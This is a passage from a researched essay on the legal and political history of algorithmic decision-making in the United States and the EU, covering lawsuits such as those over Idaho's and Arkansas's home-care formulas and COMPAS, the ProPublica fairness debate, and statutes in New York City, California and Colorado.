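The lawsuit then gave them access to the tool itself. Officials had started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. One of the remaining records listed a budget of $24 million. The software could ultimately use only 733 records. The department estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants. When staff still reconsidered budgets on request, they raised 62% of those they reviewed, though the error rate across the whole programme was probably lower because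 people who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad result. A manager testified that the department had planned regular tests of the tool but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

In March 2016 the court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their property arbitrarily. It ordered the state to improve and test the tool, write standards for appeals, and find a competent person to help each participant who appealed. It also awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in interim fees.

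A settlement the same year required the state to introduce a new system. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has still not introduced a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an official who supervises compliance. The plaintiffs won nearly every ruling, but the order that stopped the cuts helped them more than the promise of a better formula.

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. For about 17 years, nurses had used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care each disabled person needed. A new algorithm instead sorted people into tiers with fixed hours. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* records that the plaintiffs lost an average of 43% of their hours. Some went without food or lay in soiled clothing, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

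Their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, made a due process argument in federal court. A judge barred the state from cutting the hours of Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, without an adequate explanation. She died eleven days later, aged 90, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. In state court, the lawyers argued that the agency's public notice of its new rules had not mentioned the algorithm. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary restraining order on that ground in November 2017.

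The second argument was easier to prove because the lawyers only had to show a gap in a published notice, but the state could undo the resulting win. A judge barred the algorithm in May 2018 until the agency adopted it properly, and legislators approved an emergency rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

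After that, the campaign outside court mattered more. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the Legal Aid lawyers, describes workshops across the state, a three-part television series, and videos of clients' lives that at least 30,000 people saw. Disabled people testified to legislators, who approved the permanent rules but told the agency that this was "not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

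The state dropped the algorithm but replaced it with a system that had its own problems (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *AR Choices Program Case*). Another due process suit ended in a $460,000 settlement and changes for about 11,000 people (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements*, 2023). Other states could still make the same mistake, and lawyers are challenging an algorithm that cuts home care in Nebraska (National Health Law Program, *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*).

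### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to rate its teachers. The software compared the growth in each teacher's test results with the state average, and divided the difference by its margin of error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the bottom category. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

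The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and nine teachers sued in 2014. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and even the district could not check the scores. The plaintiffs' expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis that might change every other teacher's score.

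In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores and let their due process claim go to trial. The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if secret software is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to drop the policy and leave the trade secret alone. This approach spares courts from balancing secrecy against access, as European courts have to do.

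The union lost its other three claims, including the claim that the scores were such a poor measure that using them was irrational. The judge held that public bodies may use "blunt tools". Due process therefore entitled teachers to check that their scores had been calculated correctly, but it did not require the scoring method to be good.

The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. The district had already let its SAS contract lapse in 2016 but was still considering similar products, so the ruling probably did more to keep it from resuming the practice than to end it.

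### Why Eric Loomis lost

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's software for estimating the risk of reoffending. It gives three risk scores from one to ten, and all of his were high. The judge cited the scores, the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

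Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret. Writing for the state's supreme court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) rejected this argument. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 answers it listed about his record. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

The court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determinative factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Reports must also warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minorities too high. The warnings include no guidance on how far to discount a score, so their practical effect is doubtful.

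The Houston judge described *Loomis* as a case about a "non-determinative factor". The school district had also called its scores one factor among several, but its targets for removing teachers made that impossible to believe. The home-care plaintiffs had an even clearer case, because software set their hours or budgets and they could compare these with the previous year's, whereas Loomis had no earlier sentence to compare with his. Having a person make the final decision therefore protects American public bodies from lawsuits much as it protects companies from Article 22.

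The rulings are harder to reconcile on secrecy. Loomis could check the formula's inputs but not how it used them, while the Houston judge thought a teacher needed to be able to check both. Neither ruling binds the other court.

### "Machine Bias" and the arithmetic of fairness

Seven weeks before the *Loomis* ruling, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS that Bradley's opinion cites. *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe built its scores from 137 questions and would not disclose the calculation, so the reporters tested the results instead. They used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of everyone Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched these with later arrests.

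ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the software's errors across 7,214 people awaiting trial. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

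Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own numbers mostly supported this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants the software rated higher risk were rearrested. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp) also disputed the finding of bias. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that an error in ProPublica's data processing had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changed the measure Northpointe relied on but had little effect on the error rates behind ProPublica's headline.

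Both sides could be right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness if one group is rearrested more often than the other. Chouldechova's version follows from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

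false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that is rearrested (the base rate), v is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and m is the share of rearrested people whom the tool did not flag. If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows the size of the effect.

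| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 20 | 10 |
| Flags that were right | 60% | 60% |
| Rearrested people the tool missed | 40% | 40% |
| People not rearrested whom the tool flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups, yet a person in group A who will not be rearrested is three times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. The county could raise the cut-off for group A until it flagged only 25 people, of whom 18 were rearrested. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 14%, close to group B's. But a flag would be right 72% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, and the tool would miss 32 of the 50 people in group A who were rearrested. Someone in group B could then complain that the same label overstated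 their risk. Using a different cut-off for each race would also invite a constitutional challenge.

This creates a problem for a campaign that relies on the word "bias". The vendor can truthfully cite a different measure, and most of the public cannot tell which measure matters. The charge also implies that a fairer tool would be acceptable, and the vendor can offer to build one. Campaigners can defend their choice of measure. For instance, there is a good case for giving false positives more weight where a mistake can take away a person's liberty. They can also question the data, because arrests partly reflect where police patrol, and a score can predict arrests accurately while misjudging who commits crimes. Or they can oppose such scores altogether, as many civil rights groups later did.

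### The civil rights coalition

These groups had organised before ProPublica's investigation. In February 2014 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the ACLU, the NAACP and other organisations published *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. They called for an end to high-tech profiling, fairness in automated decisions, respect for constitutional limits on surveillance, more individual control over personal information, and protection from inaccurate data. In May a White House review of big data warned that the technology could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in areas such as housing, credit and jobs. The principles had given officials language to describe the problem, but no federal statute followed.

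Discrimination law allowed the coalition to challenge private companies, which due process could not reach. In 2016 ProPublica showed that Facebook let advertisers exclude people from housing adverts by "ethnic affinity". The National Fair Housing Alliance, the ACLU and the Communications Workers of America, a union, brought legal challenges under civil rights law. In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or postcode. The claimants did not need to define a fair algorithm, because the law already prohibited the kind of exclusion Facebook's menus offered.

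The coalition moved from demanding fairness in risk scores to opposing their use. In July 2018 more than 100 organisations signed a statement that courts should not use the scores to decide who stays in jail before trial, and that any jurisdiction that did so should meet strict conditions. California passed a law that year to replace cash bail with risk assessments, but voters rejected it in November 2020 by about 56% to 44%. Some civil rights groups had opposed the law, but the bail industry forced the referendum and paid for much of the campaign against the law, so the result is weak evidence about the coalition's strength.

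### New York's task force

In August 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca proposed that city agencies publish the source code of software they used to make decisions about people, and let the public test it with their own data. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people cheat, much as the Dutch government argued about SyRI. The council instead passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which created a task force to recommend rules. Vacca, the proposal's main advocate, left office because of term limits before the task force began work.

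The task force reported in November 2019 with general recommendations, such as a central office to oversee the software. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, replied in December with *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a shadow report edited by Rashida Richardson. Meredith Whittaker, one of the institute's founders, had served on the task force. The critics complained mainly that the city never gave members a list of the systems its agencies used. Members argued at length over what counted as an automated decision system without seeing examples. The city held its first public forum almost a year after the mayor announced the members.

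The law allowed the conduct for which the shadow report blames the city. It did not require agencies to hand over information, and it let them withhold anything that might compromise public safety or reveal a vendor's secrets. Agency officials also sat on the task force with the outside experts whose questions they would have had to answer. When the council replaced Vacca's disclosure duty with a study, campaigners lost the information they needed to make the study useful. The mayor created a post to oversee algorithms, and the council later passed a narrower law on hiring software.

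### Bans on police face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco's legislators voted eight to one to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed that year, and Boston in June 2020.

In 2016 the ACLU and its partners started a national campaign to make police get council approval before buying surveillance equipment, with a model bill that cities could copy. San Francisco's ban was one clause in an ordinance of this kind.

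The campaigners also had evidence that was easy to grasp. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. That year the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. People could see that these matches were wrong without first choosing a measure of fairness. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used too low a confidence setting. The campaigners also argued that accurate software would let police track anyone, so their case did not depend on error rates alone.

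The politics were also easier than in New York. A council can ban a tool without needing agencies to explain how it works. San Francisco's police had tested face recognition but were not using it when the council voted, and the ban did not apply to businesses or federal agencies. The few places that passed early bans were mostly liberal cities, so their example may not apply elsewhere.

The bans proved hard to enforce. Within months San Francisco had to amend its ordinance because it had made staff phones unlocked by face recognition technically illegal. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run face recognition searches for them.

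### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, with support from the ACLU's state branch. Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, had gone bankrupt, and customers worried about who would buy their prints. The Act requires private companies, but not public bodies, to notify people in writing and get their written consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans. Like the French law of 1978, it regulated a practice that few companies yet depended on. No legislator voted against it.

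Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates the collection of biometric data, not automated decisions, but it matters here because individuals can sue to enforce it. Anyone "aggrieved" can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass.

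Facebook had used face recognition to suggest names for people in users' photographs. It settled an Illinois class action over this for $650 million, which was shared among about 1.6 million people. A judge approved the settlement in 2021, and later that year Facebook said it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit was probably one reason among several.

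Texas had a similar law that only its attorney general could enforce, and no attorney general sued under it until 2022. Meta, Facebook's parent company, then paid the state $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. Public enforcement can therefore cost a company more, but here it came years after private lawyers had sued and after the company had announced the shutdown.

The ACLU also used the Act to sue Clearview AI in 2020, on behalf of groups that included survivors of domestic violence. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face search engine for police. A 2022 settlement bars it from selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to the Illinois police. It can still sell to police elsewhere. Clearview could not afford to pay damages in a separate class action, so in 2025 a judge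 approved a settlement that gave the victims a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million.

Many of the lawsuits concerned employers whose staff clocked in by fingerprint. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan without consent was a separate violation. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers $17 billion. The judges suggested that legislators look at the issue, and business groups pressed for a change. In August 2024 Illinois amended the Act so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation. The amendment kept the right to sue, but under the new rule 9,500 workers could claim at most $47.5 million for the collection of their fingerprints.

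## 2019 to 2026: American statutes on automated decisions

The Illinois biometric act cost companies so much because it let individuals sue. The main federal bill on automated decisions did not include that right, and neither did the rules that New York City, California and Colorado adopted. Each relied on a public agency for enforcement and defined which software it covered.

### Congress and the Blueprint

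In April 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to make large companies assess their high-risk automated systems for bias, inaccuracy and privacy risks. The bill never got a committee vote, and its sponsors brought back revised versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

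The latest version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, applies to any "augmented critical decision process". This covers decisions that people make with the help of software, so a company could not escape the duty by having a clerk sign the result. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a digital rights group in Washington, has backed the bill since 2019. The bill has 31 House sponsors, all Democrats, in a Congress that Republicans control, and has seen no action since it went to committee (LegiScan, 2025). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Markey announced a package in July 2026 that included another bill on biased algorithms.

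The White House moved faster, and in October 2022 its science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. Civil rights groups had asked for several of these in 2014. The Blueprint had no legal force, but President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 built on it, and in March 2024 the White House budget office turned much of it into instructions for federal agencies. By that December, agencies had to stop using AI that affected people's rights unless they had assessed and tested it, checked it for discrimination, and arranged notice and human review where practicable.

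President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. That April the budget office replaced the instructions with new ones that kept impact assessments, testing and appeals for "high-impact" systems but dropped the separate duties to reduce discrimination and to let people opt out. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, removed its guidance on hiring software from its website. A new president could undo these rules without Congress because the executive branch had made them on its own authority.

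### New York City's bias audits

After New York City's task force on its agencies' algorithms produced little, the city turned to private employers. In 2020 Laurie Cumbo, the council's majority leader, sponsored a bill to regulate the sale of automated hiring tools. Many groups that wanted regulation opposed it. Twelve of them, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the AI Now Institute, told Cumbo in a letter published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2020), a New York privacy group, that they could not support the draft. They wanted the bill to cover any software that aims to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions about employment. They also wanted independent audits, penalties for using a biased tool, and a private right of action, without which they expected the law to be "little more than a dead letter". The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) testified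 that the bill would "give cover to vendors". By April 2021 an overlapping coalition was asking for a moratorium on the tools instead.

The council met some of these demands. In November 2021 it passed *Local Law 144*, which applies to employers who use the tools as well as vendors who sell them. An employer may not screen candidates with a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law also preserves people's right to sue under other laws. But it does not stop an employer from using a tool that fails its audit, and only the city can enforce it, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation.

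From the start, the definition was narrower than the coalition had wanted, because it covered only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then narrowed it further in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives a software score 55% of the weight and an interview 45% must therefore commission and publish an audit, but reversing the weights takes the employer outside the law.

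Business groups wanted a narrow definition, arguing that a broad one would burden employers, for instance by requiring bias audits of background checks, according to City & State's *NYC's law to prevent artificial intelligence bias in hiring is in limbo* (2023). At a January 2023 hearing, seven of ten speakers thought the department's reading was too narrow, including Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, according to the human resources newsletter HR Brew (2023). *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, also analysed the 46 written comments on the final draft. Industry commenters wanted to keep the words "substantially assist", while civil society groups frequently asked the city to delete them, and the words stayed. Some of the study's authors had themselves commented on the rules, but interviewees who knew the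 drafting process also described lobbying by vendors and large employers. Labour unions, which represent many of the workers affected, hardly took part in that round of comments.

The law took effect in July 2023. That autumn, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers as if applying for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

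An outsider cannot tell from these figures whether the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit might not use such tools, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might be ignoring its duties. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also missed notices that employers sent only after someone applied, and the sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates.

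The published audits look surprisingly good. Their main measure is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8, although auditors told interviewers that many tools, perhaps most, fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

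Employers had good reason to keep a bad result private. By the study's calculation, fines for not publishing could total at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a low ratio could give a rejected candidate evidence for a much larger discrimination claim.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department chose the 32 companies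 from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the sample excluded employers that had not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but refused to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complains. This leaves the main weakness in place, because a job applicant rarely knows that an unaudited tool has rejected her.

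The law has had some effect. Columbia News Service (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and some auditors found that their clients began documenting their systems properly. It is unknown whether hiring in the city became fairer, because the law leaves it unclear who uses the tools. In 2026 the council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

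### How California's definition shrank

California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 and instructed it to write rules on automated decisions, including a right to opt out. The agency's first draft, in November 2023, covered any software that processed personal information to make a decision or "facilitate" a human one. It would also have let people opt out of some profiling at work, in public places and for advertising.

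The draft narrowed in two steps. The version the agency's board released for formal comment in November 2024 covered software only if it executed a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially" facilitated it. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had financed the state's privacy ballot campaigns, thought this version still reached too far and cast the only vote against it. In May 2025 the board changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace" and removed the provisions on advertising and public places.

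Under the final text, a company substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the software's output without human involvement. For the involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European regulators' reading of "solely" in Article 22, so a decision falls outside the rules if a person reviews it conscientiously, even if the reviewer gives the score great weight.

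The companies that wanted this change had support inside the state government. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology associations argued that the drafts were too costly and went beyond what voters had authorised. A group of state legislators also argued in February 2025 that the drafts went beyond what voters had authorised, and in April Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency about the cost. The opponents' best figure came from the agency itself, which had estimated that the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. After the May changes, the agency lowered its estimate to about $1.2 billion.

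Unions and privacy groups objected to the changes and lost. Political pressure probably mattered, since the agency made the main changes that business had asked for soon after the governor intervened. But lobbying may not be the whole explanation, because the agency also had its own reasons for caution when legislators were accusing it of exceeding its powers.

A state office that reviews regulations approved the rules on 23 September 2025, according to Rijo. From January 2027, companies must tell people before they use a covered system for decisions on matters such as loans, housing, jobs or health care. People can ask how the system reached a result and, in many cases, opt out. A company can usually offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. The agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals cannot sue over breaches.

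### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

In May 2024 Colorado passed the kind of law that the Algorithmic Accountability Act's supporters had wanted. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes, assess the systems' impact, notify people, and let them correct data and appeal decisions (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

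Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree during the 2025 session, and in a special session that August they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the federal Justice Department moved to join the case. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending.

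Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators removed the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. People who receive an adverse decision keep a right to correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, to have a person reconsider the decision. Many industries are exempt. As the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out, the 2024 act will never take effect, so there is no compliance record to judge it by.

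Colorado's replacement statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, and it applies when software "materially influences" a decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). This test is broader than California's because it can cover a decision that a person makes after reading a score.

The business coalition therefore won on the duties to prevent harm, and consumer groups kept a right to notice and a limited right to review. The federal government intervened too late to explain the whole retreat, since the governor had doubted the law from the beginning and legislators had already delayed it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new text to a bipartisan committee's report. Robert Rodriguez, the 2024 act's Senate sponsor, also sponsored its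 replacement, so some of the original supporters apparently preferred a weaker law to a longer fight. The original start date was also nearly two years after signing, which gave opponents time to seek changes before any Colorado resident had used the law.

### Cost, vagueness and who decides

The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 reopened the argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, put industry's case in Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. It objected that the final rules would appear only shortly before companies had to comply, and that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. It also objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding and left the phrase undefined. The Chamber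 asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication, and for a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

The Chamber's complaint about timing is reasonable, and New York's experience supports part of its complaint about vagueness. Auditors disagreed about who counted as independent, and the city changed the required statistical measure from an average to a median partway through, which caused delays and extra work. Small employers can also struggle to get test data from the vendors who hold it.

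But industry has not always objected to vague wording, which is a risk for a company mainly when somebody else gets to interpret it. In New York, employers decided for themselves whether a tool "substantially assisted" them, and outsiders could not easily challenge their answer. Industry asked the city to keep the phrase. In Colorado, where an attorney general can challenge a company's reading and seek penalties, businesses want precise wording.

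| | Software counts when | Main duties | Enforcer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | A critical decision uses it | Impact assessments | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | No committee vote |
| New York City, 2021 | Its output stands alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Annual audit, notice | City | 18 of 391 employers had posted audits in 2023 |
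| California, 2025 | It replaces human judgement | Notice, explanation, opt-out or appeal | Privacy agency and attorney general | Starts January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 | It is a substantial factor | Duty of care, risk programme, impact assessment | Attorney general | Never took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 | It materially influences the decision | Notice, correction, limited human review | Attorney general | Starts January 2027 |

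The two texts that combined a broad definition with heavy duties never came into force. New York kept a substantial duty, but most employers could avoid it by deciding that their tools fell outside the definition. California narrowed its definition and shortened the list of covered uses. Colorado kept a fairly broad definition but dropped most of the duties. Legislators and regulators seem to have been able to bring either a broad definition or heavy duties into force, but not both, at least where companies had time to organise.

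### *Mobley v. Workday* and the older laws

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems, and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California under civil rights, age discrimination and disability laws that long predate such software.

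Workday argued that these laws did not apply to it because it was a vendor, not the employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint but let an amended one proceed in July 2024. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it, since its software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims rest on disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it.

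In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action for people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's system since September 2020. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. It denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Lin's orders determined who may sue whom but did not decide whether the software is biased.

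The case avoids several weaknesses of the newer statutes. Mobley did not need to show how much weight each employer gave the software. He could sue without persuading an agency to act, and he could sue the vendor, which New York City's law mostly does not regulate. Audits under that law would not have found the age and disability discrimination he alleges, because they cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

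But discrimination law cannot do everything the statutes were meant to do. It does not require a company to disclose that it uses software, so Mobley had to infer this from the application sites and the speed of the rejections. It does not help someone a tool rejects because of a wrong address or a misread CV. It also works slowly, and only after applicants have missed out on the jobs. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to check for discrimination before and during a tool's use.

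The disparate-impact theory also faces opposition. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. Private plaintiffs can still bring them, but two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot do so under the age discrimination law. Those rulings do not bind the California court.

Some states are adopting broader definitions. Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under the state's discrimination law, took effect in October 2025 and cover software that merely "facilitates" a human decision about employment. The state's privacy agency had abandoned almost the same wording that spring. The broader definition may have survived at the council because the council was explaining how an existing ban applied to software, while the agency was creating new duties.

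In December 2025, New York State expressly added disparate-impact claims to its human rights law. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law* (2025), an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet the business need. Rejected candidates in the city now have a clearer basis for using a low impact ratio in court. Employers have more reason to choose fair tools, but also more reason not to publish an unfavorable audit. To enforce its disclosure rule, the city will probably need inspectors to check employers that publish nothing.

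## 2020 to 2024: the campaign over the EU AI Act

While American legislators argued about which software to cover, the EU was writing a law on AI in general. The Commission's white paper of February 2020 listed opaque decision-making and discrimination among the risks of AI, concerns that had also motivated Article 22. But the AI Act that the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 gave people no right to understand or contest a decision. Its method came from the EU's safety rules for products such as toys and lifts.

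### From rights to products

The GDPR gives people rights and lets them complain when a company infringes them, whereas product-safety law sets requirements for the products themselves. A manufacturer has to meet those requirements before selling a product, document that it has done so and attach the CE mark. Inspectors can check the product later. The buyer has little to do, because the law is supposed to keep unsafe products from being sold.

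The proposal sorted AI into four levels of risk and banned a few practices. It listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including jobs, education, credit, welfare, policing and migration. It required developers of these systems to use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Developers of chatbots and similar systems had to disclose to users that these were AI, and the proposal placed almost no requirements on other systems.

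In the example of the woman refused a €5,000 loan, the credit bureau would have had to build and document its scoring software properly. The woman could not have used the Act to ask why she was refused. The bank, as a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system), would have had few duties.

The design had advantages. Regulators could act before a system harmed anyone and without waiting for a complaint, which partly answers Edwards and Veale's objection that privacy law overburdens individuals. The duties also applied whether or not a clerk signed the decision.

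The Commission based its proposal mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. It used the data protection article of the EU treaties only for specific provisions, notably the limits on police face recognition, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) noted in their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They called the absence of the affected individual from the proposal a "blind spot" but welcomed its risk-based approach.

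### A wider coalition

Digital rights groups were more hostile. On 30 November 2021 they published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a joint statement by 114 organisations, or 119 according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021).

The ten drafters included EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Bits of Freedom and Poland's Panoptykon Foundation, which all work on technology and rights. They also included Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice; PICUM, a network that supports undocumented migrants; and the European Disability Forum. The GDPR campaign had involved mainly privacy and consumer groups. The newcomers added demands such as bans on software that predicts crime or profiles asylum seekers, and accessibility rules for all AI.

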